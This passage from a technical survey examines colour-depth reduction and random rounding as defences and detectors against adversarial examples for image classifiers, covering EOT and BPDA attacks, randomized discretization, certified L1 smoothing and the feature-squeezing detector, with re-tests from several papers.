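The matching attack is expectation over transformation (EOT). It aims to increase the average loss over the defence's random choices, and estimates the gradient of that average from $k$ fresh draws at each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[J(F(t(x)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x J\big(F(t_j(x))\big).$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws, works unmodified against random crops or added noise. It fails against random rounding because the gradient for each draw is zero, so the average is also zero, even though the true average loss changes with the input. The attacker therefore combines EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which supplies a usable gradient for each draw, and averages the results.

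An attacker using EOT needs to draw new random transformations at every step. Athalye and colleagues re-tested a defence that resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a wider search as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Against some defences, the attacker may not even need to average over random draws. A 2022 paper co-written by Nicolas Papernot found that most random pre-processing defences contain too little randomness to withstand ordinary PGD.

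Randomness also complicates scoring, since the classifier can label the same image correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the next. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten of ten draws. Other testers report average accuracy over fresh draws. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer, both methods make the defence look stronger than it is.

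### Noise before colour-depth reduction

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) added uniform noise to every channel value and then applied ordinary colour-depth reduction, without retraining the classifier. They call this randomised squeezing. They first tested it on the same networks and adversarial images as Xu and colleagues, so the images had been made without accounting for the noise or the rounding. The noise was up to 0.05 either way on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, or about 13 and 26 grey levels. Each entry shows accuracy without and with the noise.

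| Defence | Clean | BIM | CW $L_2$, next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 bits | 94.6% → 85.0% | 13% → 47% | 40% → 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 93.1% → 81.3% | 29% → 51% | 84% → 73% |
| ImageNet, 5 bits | 69.4% → 63.0% | 0% → 55% | 68% → 79% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 68.0% → 61.0% | 4% → 56% | 84% → 79% |
| ImageNet, no rounding | 69.7% → 64.0% | 0% → 56% | 10% → 79% |

The noise fixes the worst weakness of plain rounding in these tests, its failure against BIM, but it reduces clean accuracy by 6 to 12 points. On ImageNet the rounding adds almost nothing. Averaged over all nine attacks, noise alone gave 67.8% accuracy and noise followed by 5-bit rounding gave 68.0%. This is unsurprising, since the root-mean-square change to a value is about 15 grey levels from the noise and only about 2.4 from 5-bit rounding.

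They then attacked the system with full knowledge of the defence, using BPDA and EOT on 100 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes. Every defence failed, so they compared how much effort it took to break each one. The table gives the number of steps until the classifier assigned the target class an average probability of 0.6, and the $L_2$ size of the change needed to give that class a high probability. The noise-only rows are for their version of region-based classification, another random defence, with the same noise.

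| Defence | Steps | Normalised $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounding | under 20 | under 0.02 |
| Noise up to 0.1, then rounding | 45 | over 0.025 |
| Noise up to 0.1 only | 35 | over 0.025 |
| Noise up to 0.2, then rounding | 140 | over 0.035 |
| Noise up to 0.2 only | 100 | over 0.035 |

If the change is the root-mean-square change per value, as in Athalye and colleagues' work, 0.02 is about 5 grey levels and 0.035 about 9. So the noise forces the attacker to alter the image more, perhaps twice as much at the higher setting. Rounding after the noise makes the attack take more steps but doesn't increase the change needed (noise alone required slightly larger changes), which suggests that rounding only makes the gradients less accurate.

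Sharad and colleagues think the extra effort could be enough where an attacker has little time or can make only small changes. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument about time, saying that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their objection seems right for attackers who can prepare an image in advance, since 140 steps is a short attack. Forcing the attacker to make a larger change is a real gain, but noise of up to 0.2 also lowers accuracy on clean images more than the figures above show, since those used half as much noise or less.

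### Rounding among many random changes

Rounding can also be one of many image changes used in a defence. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined 25 kinds of change, including blurs, crops, colour shifts and JPEG compression, and applied a random selection to each image in random order. On ImageNet, they reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work.

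The colour-precision step multiplies each value on the 0 to 1 scale by a random whole number from 8 to 200, rounds, and divides by the same number. This gives between 9 and 201 levels, sometimes with a different number for each channel. The effect is usually very mild, since only 4% of the possible choices are as coarse as 4 bits, and half of them move a value by no more than about 1.2 grey levels. Colour-depth reduction can therefore account for little of any protection the barrage gives.

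The original test combined EOT with a form of BPDA that took its gradients from small neural networks trained to imitate the transforms. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence and attacked it on Imagenette with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. Clean accuracy was 88.1%. Under attack, it fell to 52.3% when the attack used the imitation networks, 36.5% when it treated every transform as the identity, and 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

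A complex stand-in can thus be worse than the simplest one. Each pixel in an imitation network's output depended only on pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. The networks had also trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images already changed by other transforms. Neither problem arises when the identity function stands in for rounding.

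Sitawarin and colleagues went on to build the strongest defence of this type they could, using only transforms with usable gradients and tuning their settings automatically. A standard EOT attack left 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette. Their own attack left 6.3%. It differed from the standard one in three ways:

- It averaged the network's raw class scores over the draws and attacked the gap between the best wrong class and the right one, instead of averaging a separate loss for each draw.
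- It gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, which varies less between draws.
- It used a form of momentum that combines several running averages of past gradients.

All three changes reduce the effect of random variation in the gradient. The new momentum alone cut accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without any momentum cut it to 51%. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten are often enough against a fixed classifier.

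Under AutoAttack, the same defence kept 85.5% accuracy. AutoAttack stops attacking an image after the first wrong answer, which may come from one lucky draw of the random rounding. If so, the model will classify that image correctly on most later draws. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore very weak evidence that a random rounding defence is robust.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the tuned defence did better, with 29.9% accuracy under the new attack. Adding adversarial training raised this to 41.3%, but adversarial training without random transforms reached 45.3%.

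### Randomized discretization

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, designed a random rounding defence for attackers who know about it. It works with an existing classifier and gives each image its own palette:

1. Pick 100 pixels of the image at random and add Gaussian noise to their colours.
2. Choose a few of these noisy colours as the palette, favouring colours far from those already chosen.
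3. Add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of the image.
4. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest palette colour and classify the result.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five palette colours and noise with a standard deviation of 32 grey levels. The attack was PGD with 10 steps, each averaging 100 gradients. It targeted a soft version of the defence, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of the palette colours. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the real defence. The table gives accuracy under attack at three $L_\infty$ budgets on the 0 to 255 scale.

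| Defence | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Fixed rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Randomized discretization | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Soft version | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| Soft version, eight fixed colours | 51.7% | 33.6% | 15.9% |

Fixed rounding barely helps here, as in other tests where the attacker knows about it. Noise alone accounts for all of the gain at a budget of 1, but replacing pixels with palette colours adds 18 points at a budget of 4. The eight fixed colours have channel values of 64 or 192, so using them is equivalent to rounding each channel to 1 bit with a threshold of 128. With these colours, the defence was only 4.5 points better than noise alone at a budget of 4 and was worse at a budget of 1, so most of the palette's benefit depends on fitting it to the image.

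These figures are probably too high. Attacking a soft version of the rounding and transferring the images is usually weaker than running the real rounding in the forward pass, although the soft version scored about the same under a direct attack. The small number of steps is a greater concern, because Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand. Zhang and Liang tried another loss function, which lowered the figure at a budget of 4 from 28.3% to 26.4%, but the obvious next test is a longer attack with momentum.

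In a separate experiment with half as much noise and ten palette colours, randomized discretization lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 97.1% to 88.6%, and the heavier settings in the table presumably lower it further. The network in that experiment was adversarially trained on FGSM images, and the attacks came from a 2017 competition and did not account for the defence. At a budget of 8, randomized discretization kept at least 69.0% accuracy under each of the three winning attacks, and fixed rounding kept at least 61.2%. The gap between the two defences looks much smaller when the attacker ignores them.

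### A guarantee from information theory

Zhang and Liang also proved a lower limit on accuracy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how easily an observer can tell two random sources apart by their outputs, and is zero if the sources behave identically. Here the sources are the defence applied to the clean image and the defence applied to the attacked one.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image of $n$ values limits the divergence to

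$$D \le \frac{n\,\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

for any attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$. Processing both outputs by the same rule can't make them easier to tell apart, so replacing pixels with palette colours can only lower the divergence.

How much rounding lowers the divergence depends on the pixel. Consider a greyscale pixel, a palette of two greys, noise of 32 and an attacker who adds 4. With noise alone, this pixel contributes 0.0078 to the divergence. If it starts just below the midpoint between the two greys, rounding lowers its contribution to 0.005. If it starts 100 grey levels from the midpoint, its contribution falls to about 0.0001, because it nearly always rounds to the same grey before and after the attack. The full bound also includes a small term for the attacker's influence on the palette, an influence that the gradient attack on Essential Features ignored.

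Next, define the margin as the probability that the classifier gives the right answer minus the probability of its most likely wrong answer. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the attack can lower the margin by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. If $D$ is less than half the square of the clean margin, the right answer stays the most likely one. The defender can then find it by running the defence many times and taking the most common label. (The paper's printed condition has this inequality reversed, but the text above it is correct.)

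On MNIST, the guarantee is useful. Zhang and Liang shrank the digits first, because the divergence adds up over pixels. At every budget, they could then certify a larger share of images than the undefended network classified correctly under attack. In an ordinary attack test at a budget of 0.1, the defence without shrinking kept 94.4% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. Random noise may be unnecessary, though, since the certificate for fixed two-level rounding already covers 96.43% of digits at the same budget.

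On ImageNet, the guarantee holds only for budgets below about 0.1 grey levels. The margin can't exceed 1, so $D$ must be below 0.5. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels and noise of 32, noise alone meets this condition only for budgets under 0.06. The palette lowered the bound to about a third, which extends the limit to roughly 0.1. Any change to an image saved at 8 bits is at least 1 grey level, so the guarantee doesn't cover any altered 8-bit file.

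### Cutting the range at a random offset

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) obtains a stronger guarantee from a purer form of random rounding. It measures the perturbation by its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. For each channel value on the 0 to 1 scale, the method picks a random offset between 0 and $2\lambda$, cuts the range at that offset and every $2\lambda$ after it, and replaces the value with the centre of the interval it falls in. The final answer is the class that a classifier trained on such images predicts most often over all offsets.

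The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose that the attacker changes one value by $\delta_i$. The rounded value changes only if a cut falls between the old value and the new one. The cuts are $2\lambda$ apart and their position is uniformly random, so for a change smaller than $2\lambda$ the chance of this is

$$\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}.$$

If $2\lambda$ is 1, for example, changing a pixel value by 8 grey levels moves it to a different cell on 8 offsets in 255, whatever the original value. The chance that at least one value in the image changes cell is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $\|\delta\|_1/2\lambda$. On all other offsets, the classifier's input is the same, so its vote is too. No class's share of the votes can therefore change by more than $\|\delta\|_1/2\lambda$. If the winning class leads by a share $d$ of the votes, it still wins after any perturbation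 with an $L_1$ norm below $\lambda d$.

Adding the chances together is valid even if the offsets for different pixels are linked. Levine and Feizi use this to remove the randomness. They fix a pseudorandom offset for each value when they train the classifier, then shift all the offsets together by a single number. An 8-bit image has only $255 \times 2\lambda$ distinct shifts, so they can try every one and count the votes exactly. At their largest setting, this takes about 3,100 votes and 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The best earlier method, which added independent uniform noise, took 100,000 samples and 13.44 seconds, and its guarantee held with 99.9% probability.

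The earlier method's guarantee would fail if its noise were correlated across pixels. If a defender adds the same random number to two pixels, the difference between them never changes, so a classifier that relies only on that difference gives the same output every time, and averaging has no effect.

The deterministic version's guarantee holds even if an attacker knows every offset, because the protection comes from averaging over many threshold positions.

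The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and provably still labels correctly after any change within the radius. The defender chooses a noise setting for each radius, and the clean accuracy is for the classifier with that setting. The last column shows how much each value changes if the attacker spreads a change of that radius evenly across the image.

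| $L_1$ radius | Certified | Clean | Certified, earlier method | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.25% | 81.50% | 71.09% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 63.07% | 77.85% | 60.36% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 51.33% | 67.98% | 47.08% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 42.66% | 65.40% | 38.55% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 33.64% | 65.40% | 27.12% | 0.33 |

The earlier method's figures include the effect of extra training that rewards consistent answers on noisy images. The same training raised the new method's result at a radius of 4 to 36.46%. Levine and Feizi also published curves for 500 ImageNet images. Their method did better than the earlier one at all three noise settings they tried, though exact counting helped less than on CIFAR-10.

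### What the $L_1$ guarantee leaves out

The guarantee suits attacks that change very few values. A radius of 3 covers any change to a single colour pixel, since each of its three channels can move by at most 1. The guarantee is much weaker against small changes spread across the image. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 4 guarantees protection only up to an $L_2$ size of about 0.07, which is a quarter of the average change that the $L_2$ version of CW needed against an undefended network.

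The certified radii are far too small to cover realistic $L_\infty$ budgets. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by one grey level gives an $L_1$ size of 12, and a budget of 8 grey levels allows an $L_1$ size of 96. The method can certify a radius of at most $\lambda$, which it reaches when the vote is unanimous, and the largest $\lambda$ that Levine and Feizi tested was about 6.

Cells as narrow as those of ordinary colour-depth reduction would make the guarantee almost useless. With a step of 17, it could cover a total change of at most 8.5 grey levels across the whole image, such as one value changed by 8. The method therefore uses cells much wider than the brightness range. At the largest setting, they are about 12 times as wide ($2\lambda \approx 12$), so only about one value in 12 has a cut between black and white, and the rest all become the same mid-grey.

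Widening the cells further to cover an $L_\infty$ budget would destroy the picture. To cover a budget $\epsilon$ on an image of $n$ values, $\lambda$ has to be at least $n\epsilon$, and each value then has a cut with probability at most $1/(2n\epsilon)$. On average, no more than

$$n \times \frac{1}{2n\epsilon} = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}$$

values in the image keep any information. For a budget of 8/255 that is about 16 channel values, whether the photograph is from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The classifier would have to name the right class from those 16 values, and do so at every offset.

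## Using rounding to detect attacks

Xu and colleagues used rounding mainly to flag suspicious images, not as a defence by itself. Rounding barely changes the classifier's answer on most clean images but often changes it on attacked ones, so a large change suggests an attack. The system can then reject the image or take a safe action, such as returning to base in their example of a drone.

### How the detector works

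The detector classifies the image as received, then classifies several filtered copies of it. Each classification gives a probability vector, a list of the probabilities assigned to the classes. The detector measures how far each copy's vector is from the original's by adding up the absolute differences, which gives an $L_1$ distance between 0 and 2. The image's score is the largest of these distances,

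$$s(x) = \max_k \big\| f(x) - f(T_k(x)) \big\|_1,$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability vector and $T_k$ is the $k$-th filter. The detector flags any image whose score exceeds an alarm threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold so that no more than 5% of a set of clean images exceeded it. This takes no attacked images and no training, but every filter adds one more run of the classifier.

They took the largest distance because different filters suit different attacks. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few.

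The CIFAR-10 detector used 5-bit rounding, a 2 by 2 median filter and non-local means, which replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches nearby. Its alarm threshold was 1.1402. The following example uses invented probabilities. An attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that a three-class classifier labels it a frog.

| Copy | Dog | Frog | Ship | Distance from unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
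| Unfiltered | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 | – |
| 5-bit rounding | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Median filter | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| Non-local means | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

For the median filter, the distance is 0.75 + 0.77 + 0.02 = 1.54. This is the largest of the three distances and exceeds the threshold of 1.1402, so the detector flags the image. A detector that used only 5-bit rounding would have missed it, because the distance for that filter is below its own threshold of 0.3301.

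The distance between the predictions for the original and filtered images is always twice the probability that moves between classes. An alarm on CIFAR-10 therefore requires at least 57% of the probability to move, so the detector can miss attacks that only just succeed. If an attacked image of a dog scores 0.55 for frog and 0.45 for dog, and filtering raises the dog score to 1, the distance is 1.10, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce confident wrong answers because they expected an operator to reject unconfident ones anyway. The detector therefore needs a separate check that rejects unconfident answers.

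### Detection rates

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on images from eleven attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, and on an equal number of clean images. They used a random half of the images to set the alarm threshold and the other half to measure the results. The figures are for the best combination of filters on each data set.

| Data set | Alarm threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
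|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

A failed attack is an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly. Flagging failed attacks can warn an operator that someone is probing the system, but the detector misses at least three in four of them.

On photographs, detection varied widely between attacks, which the overall rates don't show. The CIFAR-10 detector flagged at least 98% of the images from every version of CW, but only 55% of those from BIM and 21% of those from FGSM. Since FGSM fooled the classifier on 85% of photographs, an attacker using it would have succeeded undetected on roughly two in three.

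### What colour depth contributes

Xu and colleagues also tested each filter alone, with its own alarm threshold. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each filter flagged.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 90.3% | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 bits | 65.6% | 2.2% | 29.3% |
| 3 bits | – | 40.9% | 75.1% |
| 4 bits | – | 44.6% | 66.4% |
| 5 bits | – | 30.9% | 60.6% |
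| 2 by 2 median | 86.8% | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| Best combination | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Coarse rounding detects few attacks on CIFAR-10 because it changes the classifier's answer on too many clean photographs. At 1 bit, the alarm threshold had to be 1.9997 out of a possible 2 to keep false alarms near 5%, so hardly any attack could exceed it. At 5 bits, clean images score low, but many attacked images also score low.

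On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detects almost as many attacks as it does when combined with rounding and non-local means. The published percentages correspond to 454 of 543 successful attacks detected by the median filter alone and 459 by the combination. The results don't show whether rounding or non-local means was responsible for the five extra detections. Removing rounding from this detector would probably make no noticeable difference.

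On ImageNet, 3-bit rounding alone came within seven points of the median filter. The best combination used 5-bit rounding and scored 4.3 points higher than the median filter, but part of that difference may come from the combination's higher false-alarm rate.

Rounding is most useful for detecting attacks on MNIST. One-bit rounding flagged at least 98% of the images from every $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attack but only about 56% of those from the $L_0$ version of CW. The median filter complements it by flagging 82% to 94% of the CW $L_0$ images.

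Even 56% is surprising, because 1-bit rounding had not restored the correct label on any of those images. The alarm threshold for this filter was 0.0005, so the detector raised an alarm if as little as 0.025% of the probability moved. The classifier is so confident on clean digits that rounding hardly changes its probabilities. The MNIST detector therefore partly tests whether the classifier is as confident as usual, and it can flag an attack that rounding does not undo.

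Smoothing alone may also be enough to detect CW attacks on MNIST. In their companion note on these attacks, Xu and colleagues reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 for a simplified detector without rounding.

### What an alarm means

The tests used as many attacked images as clean ones, but in most real systems attacks are rare. If a share $p$ of inputs are successful attacks, and the detector flags a share $D$ of those and a share $F$ of clean images, the share of alarms that are real is

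$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs, the CIFAR-10 detector would flag 845 of the 1,000 attacks and about 49,250 of the 999,000 clean images, so only 1.7% of its alarms would be real. The figure would be 2.4% for the MNIST detector and 1.0% for the ImageNet detector. Attacks would have to make up 5.5% of all inputs before half of the CIFAR-10 detector's alarms were real.

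Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. To compare their detector fairly with MagNet, which filters images with a trained neural network, Xu and colleagues matched MagNet's lower false alarm rates. When their detector flagged 1.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it caught 61.88% of successful attacks. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, 4.6% of its alarms would be real. When it flagged 0.40% of clean digits, it caught 78.75% of successful attacks, and 16% of its alarms would be real at the same attack rate.

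For half of the alarms to be real at that attack rate, a detector that caught 84.5% of attacks could flag no more than about one clean image in 1,200. Setting such a threshold takes a lot of clean data. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, which proposes a different detector, give a standard rule for this. Sort the scores of $n$ clean images from lowest to highest and use the score in position

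$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the alarm threshold, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate wanted. If future clean images come from the same source, the chance that one of them exceeds this threshold is at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible calibration sets. For $\alpha$ of one in 1,200, the position exists only if there are at least 1,199 calibration images, and a reliable estimate needs many more.

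Xu and colleagues had only about 450 clean ImageNet images to set the threshold and another 450 or so to check it. That is probably one reason the detector flagged 8.33% of clean images instead of 5%. A new camera or a change in lighting could raise the rate further, because the calibration images would no longer represent the incoming ones.

A single alarm is weak evidence, but an operator who can link images to a client can count that client's alarms. If false alarms occur at random, about one honest client in 17,000 would trigger five or more in ten clean images. If the CIFAR-10 detector catches an attacker's images 84.5% of the time, the attacker would nearly always trigger at least five in ten. However, an attacker using FGSM would trigger only two on average, and an honest client with an unusual camera might trigger alarms constantly.

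### An adaptive attack on the combined detector

An attacker who knows about the detector needs a misclassified image whose class probabilities barely change after filtering. *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes such an attack on an early version of the detector with two filters, rounding and a 2 by 2 median. That version compared the probability vectors for the original image and its two filtered copies, and on MNIST it raised an alarm if the largest distance between any two exceeded 0.3076.

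The attack ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and used gradients from both. It did not use gradients from the rounded version, but included that version when computing the detection score. It kept only misclassified images that scored below the alarm threshold. The attack succeeded on every image tested.

| Data set | Rounding | Average $L_2$ change | Average score |
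|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit | 4.76 | 0.209 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 bits | 0.601 | 0.168 |

The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging. A change of 0.601 is about 3 grey levels per value. The attacked photographs scored below the clean average of 0.225, so they appeared less suspicious than the originals.

It also shows that the paper's attack on rounding alone was inefficient. That attack needed an average change of 0.945 at 3 bits, 4.4 times the change needed without any defence. But an image with such a low score will nearly always stay misclassified after rounding, so an attacker facing only the rounding needs no more than about 0.601, or 2.8 times the undefended change.

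On MNIST, the paper calls an $L_2$ change of 4.76 "still very small". This is hard to accept, because such a change is enough to turn about 90 black pixels mid-grey and is more than three times the budget at which Schott and colleagues tested their networks. The attack showed that altered digits can evade detection, but not that they can do so within a budget most researchers would allow.

### The reply on MNIST

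Xu and colleagues ran the same attack code on their newer MNIST detector, whose alarm threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundredth of the earlier one. With no limit on how much the image could change, the attack succeeded on 68% of digits when it was untargeted, meaning any wrong class counted as a success. It succeeded on 44% when the target was the next class and 24% when the target was the least likely class. The successful untargeted images had an average $L_2$ change of 2.80, and their largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.79.

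They attributed the lower success rates to the stricter threshold and a better classifier. Both may have mattered, but the attack was also weak because it relied on random restarts to find images that remained adversarial after rounding. BPDA had not yet been published. The detector therefore fails on at least 68% of digits when changes are unlimited, and a better search might well raise that figure.

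Xu and colleagues then objected, reasonably, that an attacker with no limit can make a digit unrecognisable. When they capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of digits and the targeted ones on none. But they describe clipping the perturbations to the cap, not searching for the best perturbation within it. An attack that minimises the $L_2$ change can change some pixels by more than 0.3, and clipping those changes afterwards can easily make the attack fail. With attacks suited to the $L_\infty$ norm, Schott and colleagues fooled a 1-bit MNIST classifier on 36% of digits under the same cap. Their attacks did not have to evade a detector as well, so the true rate here could be lower than 36%, but the result from clipping is not evidence that the true rate is close to 1%.

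The reply covers only MNIST, because Xu and colleagues had no version of the non-local means filter that the attack could use. Its main argument, that the final alarm threshold is a hundred times as strict, would not apply to CIFAR-10, where the final threshold is 1.1402, or 3.7 times as lenient as 0.3076. This threshold makes the CIFAR-10 detector easier to evade, although the extra filter might make it harder.

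### Random rounding thresholds

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the detector unpredictable by drawing the MNIST rounding threshold from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. They then tested a simple countermeasure in which the attacker searched for images that evaded detection at all three thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives the attack's success rates, again with no limit on the changes.

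| Rounding threshold | Attack prepared for | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random | 0.5 | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random | 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Most of the apparent gain disappears once the attacker allows for the randomness. For the least likely class, the attack did 4.5 points better than against the fixed threshold, though with 100 digits this could be chance. The attacker did have to change the images more. The average $L_2$ change for the untargeted attack rose from 2.80 to 3.63. Three rounding thresholds are also a crude model of a continuous distribution. EOT with BPDA would probably do better, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

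### Stronger versions of ordinary attacks

Sharma and Chen strengthened the attacks without taking the filters into account, and these attacks evaded the final detectors for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the same classifiers and alarm thresholds as Xu and colleagues. Besides CW and BIM, they tried EAD, a variant of CW that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes and so concentrates them in fewer pixels. In both CW and EAD, a higher $\kappa$ means the wrong class must lead by a wider margin. These are some of their untargeted results on 100 images from each data set.

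| Data set | Attack | Evaded the detector | Average $L_2$ change | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EAD, $\kappa = 10$ | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | EAD, $\kappa = 30$ | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | BIM | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, $\kappa = 10$ | 46% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW, $\kappa = 50$ | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 100% | 1.83 | 0.07 |

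When the wrong class wins by a wide margin, the filters no longer change the answer, and the score falls towards zero.

For CIFAR-10, these results fill the gap that the reply left. BIM, allowed to change each pixel value by up to about 18 grey levels, got every photograph past the complete detector, including non-local means. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal, although this limit is more than twice the usual 8. The attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* needed much smaller changes but was tested against only two of the three filters. An adaptive attack on all three would very likely succeed with smaller changes than Sharma and Chen used.

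The MNIST detector did better. Every attack that reliably evaded it changed some pixels by more than 0.8, and BIM visibly damaged the digits. No attack in these experiments reliably evaded it with changes of 0.3 or less, but the experiments were not a proper search for one. An attacker who is free to change a few pixels a lot can evade the detector using EAD at $\kappa = 30$, and Sharma and Chen found the resulting digits still easy to read.

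### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use feature squeezing as a baseline for their own detectors and test it with attacks that aren't designed to evade it. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, found that it flagged 100% of PGD images, 14% of CW images and 5% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255. If they set the alarm threshold in the usual way, the detector would also flag 5% of clean images, so it could not tell FGSM images from clean ones.

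The other two figures are nearly the reverse of those from Xu and colleagues, whose detector caught almost all CW images but only 55% of those from BIM, an attack closely related to PGD. The cause is unclear because Li and Shoukry don't report this baseline's filters or false alarm rate. Their test gave CW a fixed $L_\infty$ budget, which may have made its images behave differently. At the least, a detection rate measured on one version of an attack is a poor guide to the rate on another version.

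Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 with a wider range of attacks. Their version used only median smoothing, so the results don't measure the effect of reducing colour depth. It allowed 20% false alarms. Its accuracy at telling clean from attacked images was 86.0% for CW, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM. For blurring, rotation, single-pixel changes and changes to an image's frequencies, accuracy was between 50% and 53%, about as good as guessing.

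Their own detector does use rounding, but based on prime numbers. It multiplies each pixel value on the 0 to 1 scale by $10^k$, drops the fraction, and moves the result to the prime just below or just above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With $k = 2$, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the output is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the image's neighbours twice, once using the rounded images and once using the network's internal features, and treats a mismatch as a sign of attack.

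Kaul and colleagues report accuracy above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks made without knowledge of the defence, and 84% to 90% for attackers who know everything except the secret bits. The rounding itself probably contributes little to this accuracy. With $k = 4$, the value they use to illustrate their theory, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, while adjacent grey levels in an 8-bit image are about 39 apart. Two different grey levels therefore never round to the same prime under the same bit, so the rounding can't erase the smallest change to an 8-bit image. At that setting, the detector in effect compares the network's features with the original pixels.

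A stricter test attacks each detector through its own score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, ran this test on CIFAR-10 against four established detectors that use the classifier's confidence or internal signals. The attacks ran for 80 steps at a budget of 8/255, and the detectors accepted between 98% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier. The paper's own detector, a second network trained on attacks designed to evade it, accepted 57%, compared with 99.8% without that training. The trained detector still accepted 96% of images from a CW attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3.

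They did not include feature squeezing, but a tester could attack it in the same way by searching within the budget for an image $x'$ that maximises

$$J\big(F(x')\big) - \lambda\, s(x'),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss, $s$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight evasion gets. The rounding would need BPDA, but the median filter has a usable gradient of its own. An image counts as a success only if the classifier gets it wrong and its score, computed with the real filters, stays below the alarm threshold.
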